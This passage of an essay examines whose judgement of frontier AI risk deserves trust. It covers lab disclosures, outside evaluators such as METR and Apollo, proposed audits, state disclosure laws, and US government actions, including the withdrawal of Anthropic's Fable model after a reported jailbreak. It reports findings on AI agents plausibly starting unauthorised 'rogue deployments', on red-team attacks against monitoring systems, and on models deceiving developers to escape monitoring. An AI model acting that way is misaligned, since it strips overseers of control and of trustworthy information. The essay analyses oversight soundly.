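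| Risk report | Anthropic argues that the risk is very low | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence it describes |
| Outside review | METR reads confidential material and publishes an opinion | METR's reasoning, but not much of the evidence |
| News coverage | Journalists report the claim | Whether they quote both documents fairly |
| Law | From 2027, Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The state attorney general can sue, and from 2028 an auditor can read unredacted documents |

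According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published on 8 May 2026, the evaluators read a draft of an internal Anthropic review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every place where confidential evidence had influenced their conclusions. These marks matter because Anthropic's report relied substantially on such evidence. Readers benefit from a second assessment by an organisation with different interests, but they still cannot examine the confidential evidence that both organisations saw.

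METR's review also came late, about three months after the report. Its review of the corresponding section in Anthropic's August report appeared on 5 November. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

The legal stage adds less than it seems to, because the Illinois ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A prosecutor could use the ban against a lab that invented a test result, but "very low" is a judgement, and proving it unreasonable would take experts who had seen the lab's evidence.

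### Why the labs' word may mislead

The most obvious objection is financial. A lab loses sales if it delays a model, and many of its staff own shares in the company. The people who decide whether a system is too risky to release are also trying to release it before competitors release theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which came after regulators had for years let Boeing certify much of its own work.

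A company can also mislead without publishing anything false. Suppose that a model has a dangerous tendency and that each test has a 20 per cent chance of revealing it. A lab runs ten independent tests and publishes them all, and every result is clean. A dangerous model would produce ten clean results only

0.8^10 = 11 per cent

of the time. If a safe model always passes, the results divide the odds of danger by about nine. Now suppose that the lab runs the same ten tests but publishes only one clean result. A dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least one test, since the chance of failing all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The published result therefore tells the reader almost nothing. What a clean result is worth depends on how the lab chose it, and outsiders seldom know that. A lab could solve much of this problem by announcing its tests in advance and publishing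 every result.

Academics could correct the labs' account if they did not depend on the labs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares $1.5 billion of US government money for non-defence academic AI research with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The comparison is several years old, and industry spending is now far higher. The paper argues that reliance on companies' data and computers already influences which questions safety researchers study. Smaller gifts also create ties to the labs. MATS, the best-known training programme for safety researchers, lists a gift of $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products in March 2026 on its *Financial Transparency* page.

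These figures show who has the money and equipment, but not whether company support changes what academics conclude. The drug-trial figures that Goldman cites, by contrast, come from comparing the conclusions of studies with different sponsors. Company support is more likely to affect which subjects academics choose. A researcher with four GPUs will tend to study small open models, or whatever a company lets customers do with a large one, and to avoid questions that require a frontier model's training data.

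The last objection concerns warnings of danger. Critics argue that when a company says its product might end the world, it is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Such a warning can also lead people to think that only the company's own experts can handle the technology, and distract them from ordinary faults such as errors and bias. An early target was OpenAI, which announced in February 2019 that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

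People usually give extra weight to an admission that harms the speaker, because a speaker has little reason to invent one. If talk of catastrophe helps a lab raise money, listeners should not give the lab's warnings that extra weight, though the warnings may still be true.

### What supports the labs' authority

The labs' defenders can reply that insiders have evidence that nobody else has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside four companies. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down. METR could not have reached either conclusion using only the companies' public products, because it needed their most capable internal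 models and information about how staff used and monitored them.

Some disclosures also put the company that makes them at a disadvantage. When OpenAI published its models' loss values in the dispute over perplexity, it showed competitors how well its models performed. Anthropic and OpenAI each let a METR employee attack their systems for monitoring AI agents for three weeks, and METR reported that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Disclosing such weaknesses is unlikely to attract customers. This suggests that, as a rough rule, an admission of a specific, fixable failure deserves more trust than a general warning about the technology's power, because it is much harder to use as advertising.

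Concern about dangerous machines is also older than the labs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Müller and Bostrom polled experts about existential catastrophe in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the worry cannot have begun as marketing for those companies. However, this history does not explain why a company repeats the worry now. Several of the labs were also founded by people who already held it, so the labs' agreement is not independent confirmation.

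### When insiders keep their authority and when they lose it

An employer's disagreement is the clearest test of an insider's position. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, already known for her work on face analysis with Joy Buolamwini, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and colleagues inside and outside the company had written a paper about large language models' energy use, the prejudices in their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described.

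Gebru lost her access to Google's systems and any say over what its researchers published, but she kept her authority among other researchers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Its argument relied on public evidence, so readers could judge Dean's complaint for themselves. Gebru already had a reputation that did not depend on her employer, and later in 2021 she founded an independent research institute. Geoffrey Hinton was in a similar position when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, because his standing came from decades of published work.

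Staff whose evidence is confidential are in a weaker position. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held important information about risks, had little obligation to share it, and used confidentiality agreements to stop staff from doing so. When he left OpenAI, one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former staff's shares.

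Kokotajlo's willingness to accept that loss is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that his forecasts are right, and the public could not see the documents that might have settled the matter. Jacob Coxon faced the same difficulty in New York. Former staff do not see the models a lab develops after they leave, so their inside knowledge is most valuable in the first months after leaving and for claims about particular events. A former employee can be well placed to report that managers cut a test short, but a forecast that humanity will probably lose control depends on much that no employee has seen.

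Whistleblower laws are meant to let staff report a problem without losing their jobs or their access. The newest American laws would probably not have helped Gebru. Illinois protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report violations of a law about catastrophes. That law does not cover bias or energy use.

### Who tests the labs' models

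Several outside evaluators now test frontier models, though Brundage and colleagues report that most of them get no more access than an ordinary customer. Even those with more access usually have a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. Companies have changed a model during a test without warning. Evaluators have rarely seen training data or a model's internal workings, and their tests can only establish a minimum level of danger, since a model may be capable of worse than they found.

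Four bodies have had better access than most:

| | Access | Funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Internal models and records at four companies, and staff working inside two | Donations and some government money, none from AI companies, but many free model tokens | Companies could not veto its 2026 risk report, but could redact their own information |
| Apollo Research | Tests for all the major labs, some before release | Began with philanthropic grants; investors since January 2026 | Publishes some findings; contract terms mostly confidential |
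| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, sometimes with internal documents | British government | Publishes some findings; depends on agreements with labs |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release | US government | Publishes some findings; depends on agreements with labs |

METR tries to stay financially independent of frontier labs. It says it refuses donations from their employees as well as from the labs themselves, and that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs the labs' cooperation. In a note to its risk report, METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before approving the use of their confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took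 part and then left.

The companies could also redact material. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented beneath the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which is a fair description of voluntary testing. Even so, METR published a conclusion about rogue deployments that the companies would not have chosen to publicise, and it deserves credit for describing the concessions it made to do so.

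Confidentiality also limits what an evaluator's staff can discuss with each other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest levels, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but also means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake.

Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their overseers, has a different conflict of interest: a lab could become a customer of the firm that tests its models. Apollo started as a nonprofit funded by donors, including a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and had raised money from investors (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring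 AI agents, starting with leading companies that build or use them. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Kokotajlo holds the first of these seats. These directors can resist bad decisions, but the incentive to make them remains.

Government institutes don't need investors, and a company may be less willing to refuse a government than to refuse a charity. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed, but doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. The four bodies are also not entirely separate. The UK institute, for example, helps fund METR and partners with it.

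Apollo Research now argues that testing only a finished model comes too late. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the reasoning is sound, since an outsider who arrives the week before a launch cannot see a danger that arose during training. But evaluators who spend months among a lab's staff, using its equipment and obeying its secrecy rules, may come to see problems as the staff do.

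### From testing to auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check frontier labs' claims and judge their practices against a standard. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the top two levels.

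They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at the lowest level. METR itself has been more modest, explaining in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. The wording matters to officials because people trust a company more when they hear it has passed an audit, and may not ask what the auditor could see.

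The paper's many authors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, but several have a stake in the proposal. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute that campaigns for such audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports. Other authors work for METR, Apollo and companies in insurance and product testing, some of which could gain work if the proposal were adopted. They openly present historical evidence that counts against auditing as well as evidence that favours it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, and missed the fraud that destroyed both companies. Brundage and colleagues conclude that ordinary audits have a poor record of catching deliberate deception.

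### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states require AI labs to disclose some information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three states' rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds details on audits and whistleblowers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
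| Model covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same, and over $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Size of large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life |
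| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Large developers in all three states must publish information about how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to Wilson Sonsini, protected employees in California can also sue over retaliation.

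The definition of a covered model may leave a large gap, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold according to its published training figures. Illinois counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. If Anthropic's figures include all three, these rules would not require it to publish a risk summary for those models, though it could still choose to.

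The definition of an incident is narrow too. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would therefore go unreported, whereas aviation became safer partly because pilots and airlines report theirs.

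### Who may audit a lab in Illinois

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly did not limit the work to a licensed profession. An auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by engaging specialists. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

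The act does not define "financial interest", so the evaluators who know most about frontier models can't be sure they would qualify as auditors. METR takes no money from labs but uses many of their tokens for free. Apollo might have sold monitoring software to the company it was auditing. If either counts as a financial interest, the act would exclude some of the most experienced candidates. If neither does, it would permit an arrangement much like Andersen's with Enron. The audit rules also let the developer choose a new auditor each year and impose no waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend both a waiting period and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

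The auditor sees more than either the public or the government. It may read unredacted documents, although the developer can require it to do so on the developer's premises and without taking copies. The auditor's report must explain its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials also receive the redacted copy.

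The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has obeyed the act, which largely means whether it has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The rule should still make it harder for a lab to announce a safety procedure and then quietly drop it under commercial pressure, which outsiders can hardly detect at present. But a favourable audit will not mean that independent experts have found the lab's models safe, and news reports will need to make that clear.

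### What large companies admit

Disclosure laws rely on companies to describe the risks that matter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, tested how far companies already do this. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They then used a language model to search these for passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications.

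Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. The estimate implies that about 65 of the 100 smaller companies in the sample acknowledged none. This is less alarming for a mining firm or a restaurant chain, which may barely use AI. Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to mention it.

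Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of the specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who had also rated how responsible each type of company was for dealing with each risk. Companies rated more responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals. None of the 100 mentioned that companies might race each other at the expense of safety, or that AI might concentrate power in a few hands. The specialists rated these risks among the most severe, and a developer that raised either would be accusing itself.

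The panel was weighted towards people who already worked on AI risk, so the comparison is weighted towards their views. Companies might also address risks they never mention, or mention risks they do nothing about. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported measures against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk each measure addressed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data.

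These results also count against the argument that fear is good marketing, at least as a general account of the industry. If warnings of danger reliably attracted investors, companies would put them in the documents that investors read. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might develop dangerous capabilities, so at most four of the 13 developers did. The argument could still hold for the labs that critics most often accuse, because the sample included only listed companies and so left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

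## How governments choose whose judgement of AI risk to follow

Disclosures and outside tests give officials evidence about a model, but someone still has to decide whose interpretation of that evidence to trust. Officials make part of that decision when a committee chair picks the witnesses for a hearing or a minister appoints an advisory group. Donors and companies can also influence whom officials hear from, the former by paying for a fellow in a legislator's office and the latter by hiring a lobbyist.

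### Hearings and advisory groups

Hearings leave the best public record, because anyone can read the transcript and see who spoke. Sam Altman opened the US Congress's study of generative AI on 16 May 2023 by urging senators to set rules for his industry. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight hearings and three Senate briefings after that one. The party leaders on a committee choose the witnesses, so a witness list partly reflects what the members already wanted to hear.

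Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held nine closed "insight forums" on AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with trade union and civil rights leaders. The policy roadmap that followed in May 2024 concentrated on innovation but had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, takes this section as a sign of the safety community's political influence. The section is weak evidence of that, since almost any plan for a new technology would discuss its risks. Frazier himself notes that an open letter calling for a moratorium had done nothing to slow development.

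In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board. Thirteen of them ran companies, and ten of those were technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other nine were public officials, civil rights advocates and researchers. The board was supposed to advise on protecting services such as power and transport, which private companies mostly run, so executives had relevant knowledge. But several were also advising on the safety of their own products. In January 2025 the incoming administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one.

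### Fellows, summits and lobbying

Few legislators employ anyone who has trained an AI model, and fellowships fill the gap. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics objected that a donor with strong views about catastrophic risk was helping to decide which advisers were available. Senators supervise their fellows and can ignore their advice, but a senator who lacks technical knowledge may not notice when that advice is slanted. The executive branch is now building its own pool of outside experts. A presidential memorandum calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", according to AI Brief's *White House orders faster AI adoption across national security agencies* (2026).

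The government hosting a summit chooses both the guests and the subject. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 focused on the dangers of frontier models, and more than 100 civil society organisations and individuals complained that the government had shut out the people AI affected most. France invited many more people to its summit in February 2025 and gave more attention to investment and jobs, although the risks had not changed much in the intervening fifteen months.

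Public records of lobbying are patchy. OpenSecrets, which compiles US lobbying disclosures, counted 458 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 84, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. Such counts show who got access, but not what anyone said or whether it changed an official's mind. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, despite months of lobbying to weaken it.

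Companies can influence policy without meeting an official. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about capture, which happens when a regulator or adviser comes to serve the industry it is meant to examine. Their study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, has ties to the think tank RAND.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
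|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or hiring the researchers who might give independent advice | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
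| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

These impressions come from a small group of people, some of whom may have been repeating one another, and do not measure how much influence any channel has. The group mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

The industry has since divided more openly, and officials can no longer assume it has a single position on regulation, if it ever did. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a network of political committees, with more than $100 million, to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

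### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to choose between groups of experts with similar credentials. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the bill. Yann LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, both prominent in machine learning. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so Newsom could not use the award to decide between the two sides.

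The experts' interests also did not clearly distinguish the bill's supporters from its opponents. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, and Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which also opposed it. Among the supporters, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, an arm of which had co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services. He gave up his stake in the company after critics pointed this out. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, but more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

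Much of the dispute was about matters on which none of these scientists had special authority, so by Ballantyne's standard, scientists on both sides were trespassing. Li, for example, argued that the bill would hurt open models, universities and small companies. Whether it would have done so depended on how developers, investors and courts responded to new legal duties, and a career in neural network research is only modest preparation for predicting that.

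Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without deciding who was right about the risk of catastrophe. He agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to help develop a better approach. Li had opposed the bill, and its supporters could fairly complain that she was now advising on its replacement. Despite her opposition, the group's report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Newsom signed a law with similar features that September.

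### The EU's scientific panel

The EU wrote rules for choosing its experts before any particular dispute arose. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise on general-purpose models. Members must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of gender and geography.

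The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert". It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". These apply mainly to the most capable models. An alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. It can lead to a series of steps:

1. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states.
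2. It may demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It may then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

At each stage, the experts can warn the Commission, a politically appointed body, which decides whether and how to act. This division of labour is sensible, but the independence rule excludes current lab staff, who know most about unreleased models. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, but it has to know what to ask for. The Commission has held its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it treats a warning that a powerful company disputes.

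### The American order on early access

The US government made its main decisions of 2026 through executive action, and disclosed much less about the judgements behind them.

| Decision | Who judges the danger | What officials have made public |
|---|---|---|
| June order on early access to models | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The order, but not the tests, the threshold or the framework for companies |
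| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June | Cabinet officials, after reports from companies and advice from the NSA | That controls existed and when they ended, but not the evidence |
| October task force | Its members, led by the director of national intelligence | Some members' names and a deadline for a report |

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered", after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing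 requirement. Because the measure covers only hacking, a biologist worried about engineered viruses or a researcher worried about loss of control has no formal part in deciding whether a model is covered.

Officials finished the framework for companies by the August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff took part in White House meetings on the framework, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an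 advocate of open models, had met the president the week before. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Huang's visit had anything to do with the exemption.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld them in full. One was the seven-page framework itself. For that document the government cited, among other exemptions, one for classified national security information, although a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified.

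Parts of such a scheme should stay secret, because a published hacking test would show hostile states what the NSA looks for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies hiding how officials choose the trusted partners. Fortune quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling". Officials also told the government's own testing centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

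### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos model with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the model's removal. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that users could strip away Fable's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

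The next afternoon officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. When it did not, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's report showed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. But Anthropic had sent her the report, and it is unlikely to have sent it to someone it expected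 to be hostile. An administration official replied that no other model reached Mythos's level, and a source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic overconfident.

The officials had trusted Anthropic's warning that Mythos was dangerous but not its assurance that Fable was safe. This was defensible, since a company profits from saying its product is safe. Amazon's evidence also deserved attention because Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and had much to lose by reporting it, though it also develops its own AI models. The calls from other companies are harder to weigh because officials have not disclosed whether any of the five had tested the model. If all five were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added no new evidence.

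Different parts of the US government also reached different views. Anthropic said in its statement that the government had helped test the safeguards before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials who knew the release date had not objected. Herrera and Nolan, summarising the Washington Post, write that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Axios reported that by 27 June other agencies had cleared the model and only the NSA and the Pentagon had yet to agree.

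The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The reasons for imposing the controls are also uncertain. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, denied that the controls were linked to it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, which Anthropic said nobody had raised with it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what would remove it.

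The legal basis was also unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order. On 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the government had promised in the June order not to create one.

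### The October task force

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by background. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and Sacks. None of these people is an AI scientist. In June, Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that Sacks and Michael had both publicly attacked Anthropic.

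The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. This list is broader than the one for the August framework, but it does not mention universities. Political leaders are well placed to coordinate agencies and set priorities, but they will have to rely on advisers to judge disputed technical claims, and the White House has not announced who those advisers are.

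### How China's authorities speak about AI risk

China's leaders rarely let the public see experts disagree. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an engineering professor, lectured at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The choice of lecturer shows whom the party recognises as an authority, but the published summary includes Xi's conclusions and not Zheng's arguments.

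State bodies then turn such statements into standards. A framework published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. It gave no probabilities and recorded no dissent. The country's binding rules have focused on more immediate risks. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment, much of which covers politically sensitive content. Foreign readers who quote the framework as proof that Beijing fears runaway AI should therefore check what Chinese regulators test. The same applies to Washington, where officials warn about AI in general but the NSA's classified tests measure hacking.

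### Capture, knowledge and the right to decide

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture can happen without bribery, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, and the dominant technology companies that supply it have interests of their own. The August framework fits this pattern, since three labs commented on the draft while many smaller developers never saw it.

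The Anthropic case does not fit the theory that the AI industry has captured the government. A captured government would be unlikely to have forced one of the country's most valuable AI companies to withdraw its best product, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry missed the previous administration's approach to regulation. Officials may still serve particular firms, since a company could gain from a rival's trouble. Both sides also use the charge of capture as boundary work. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which invites people to disregard its warnings without examining them.

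*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that technology companies pose the main risk of regulatory capture. It argues that these companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies threatened by AI might also capture a regulator. This is a useful correction, but it covers only the use of regulation to block competition. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried that companies would prevent or weaken regulation.

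The strongest reply to the argument about regulatory capture is that officials have no other source of the expertise they need. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites scholars who think companies must identify and reduce risks themselves, because government has so much less expertise and money. The essay agrees that companies' knowledge is necessary but argues that it is not enough, because developers know how a model behaves in tests, while many harms arise from how hospitals, employers or individual users combine it with other things. It recommends that outsiders with relevant expertise help decide where and how to reduce risk.

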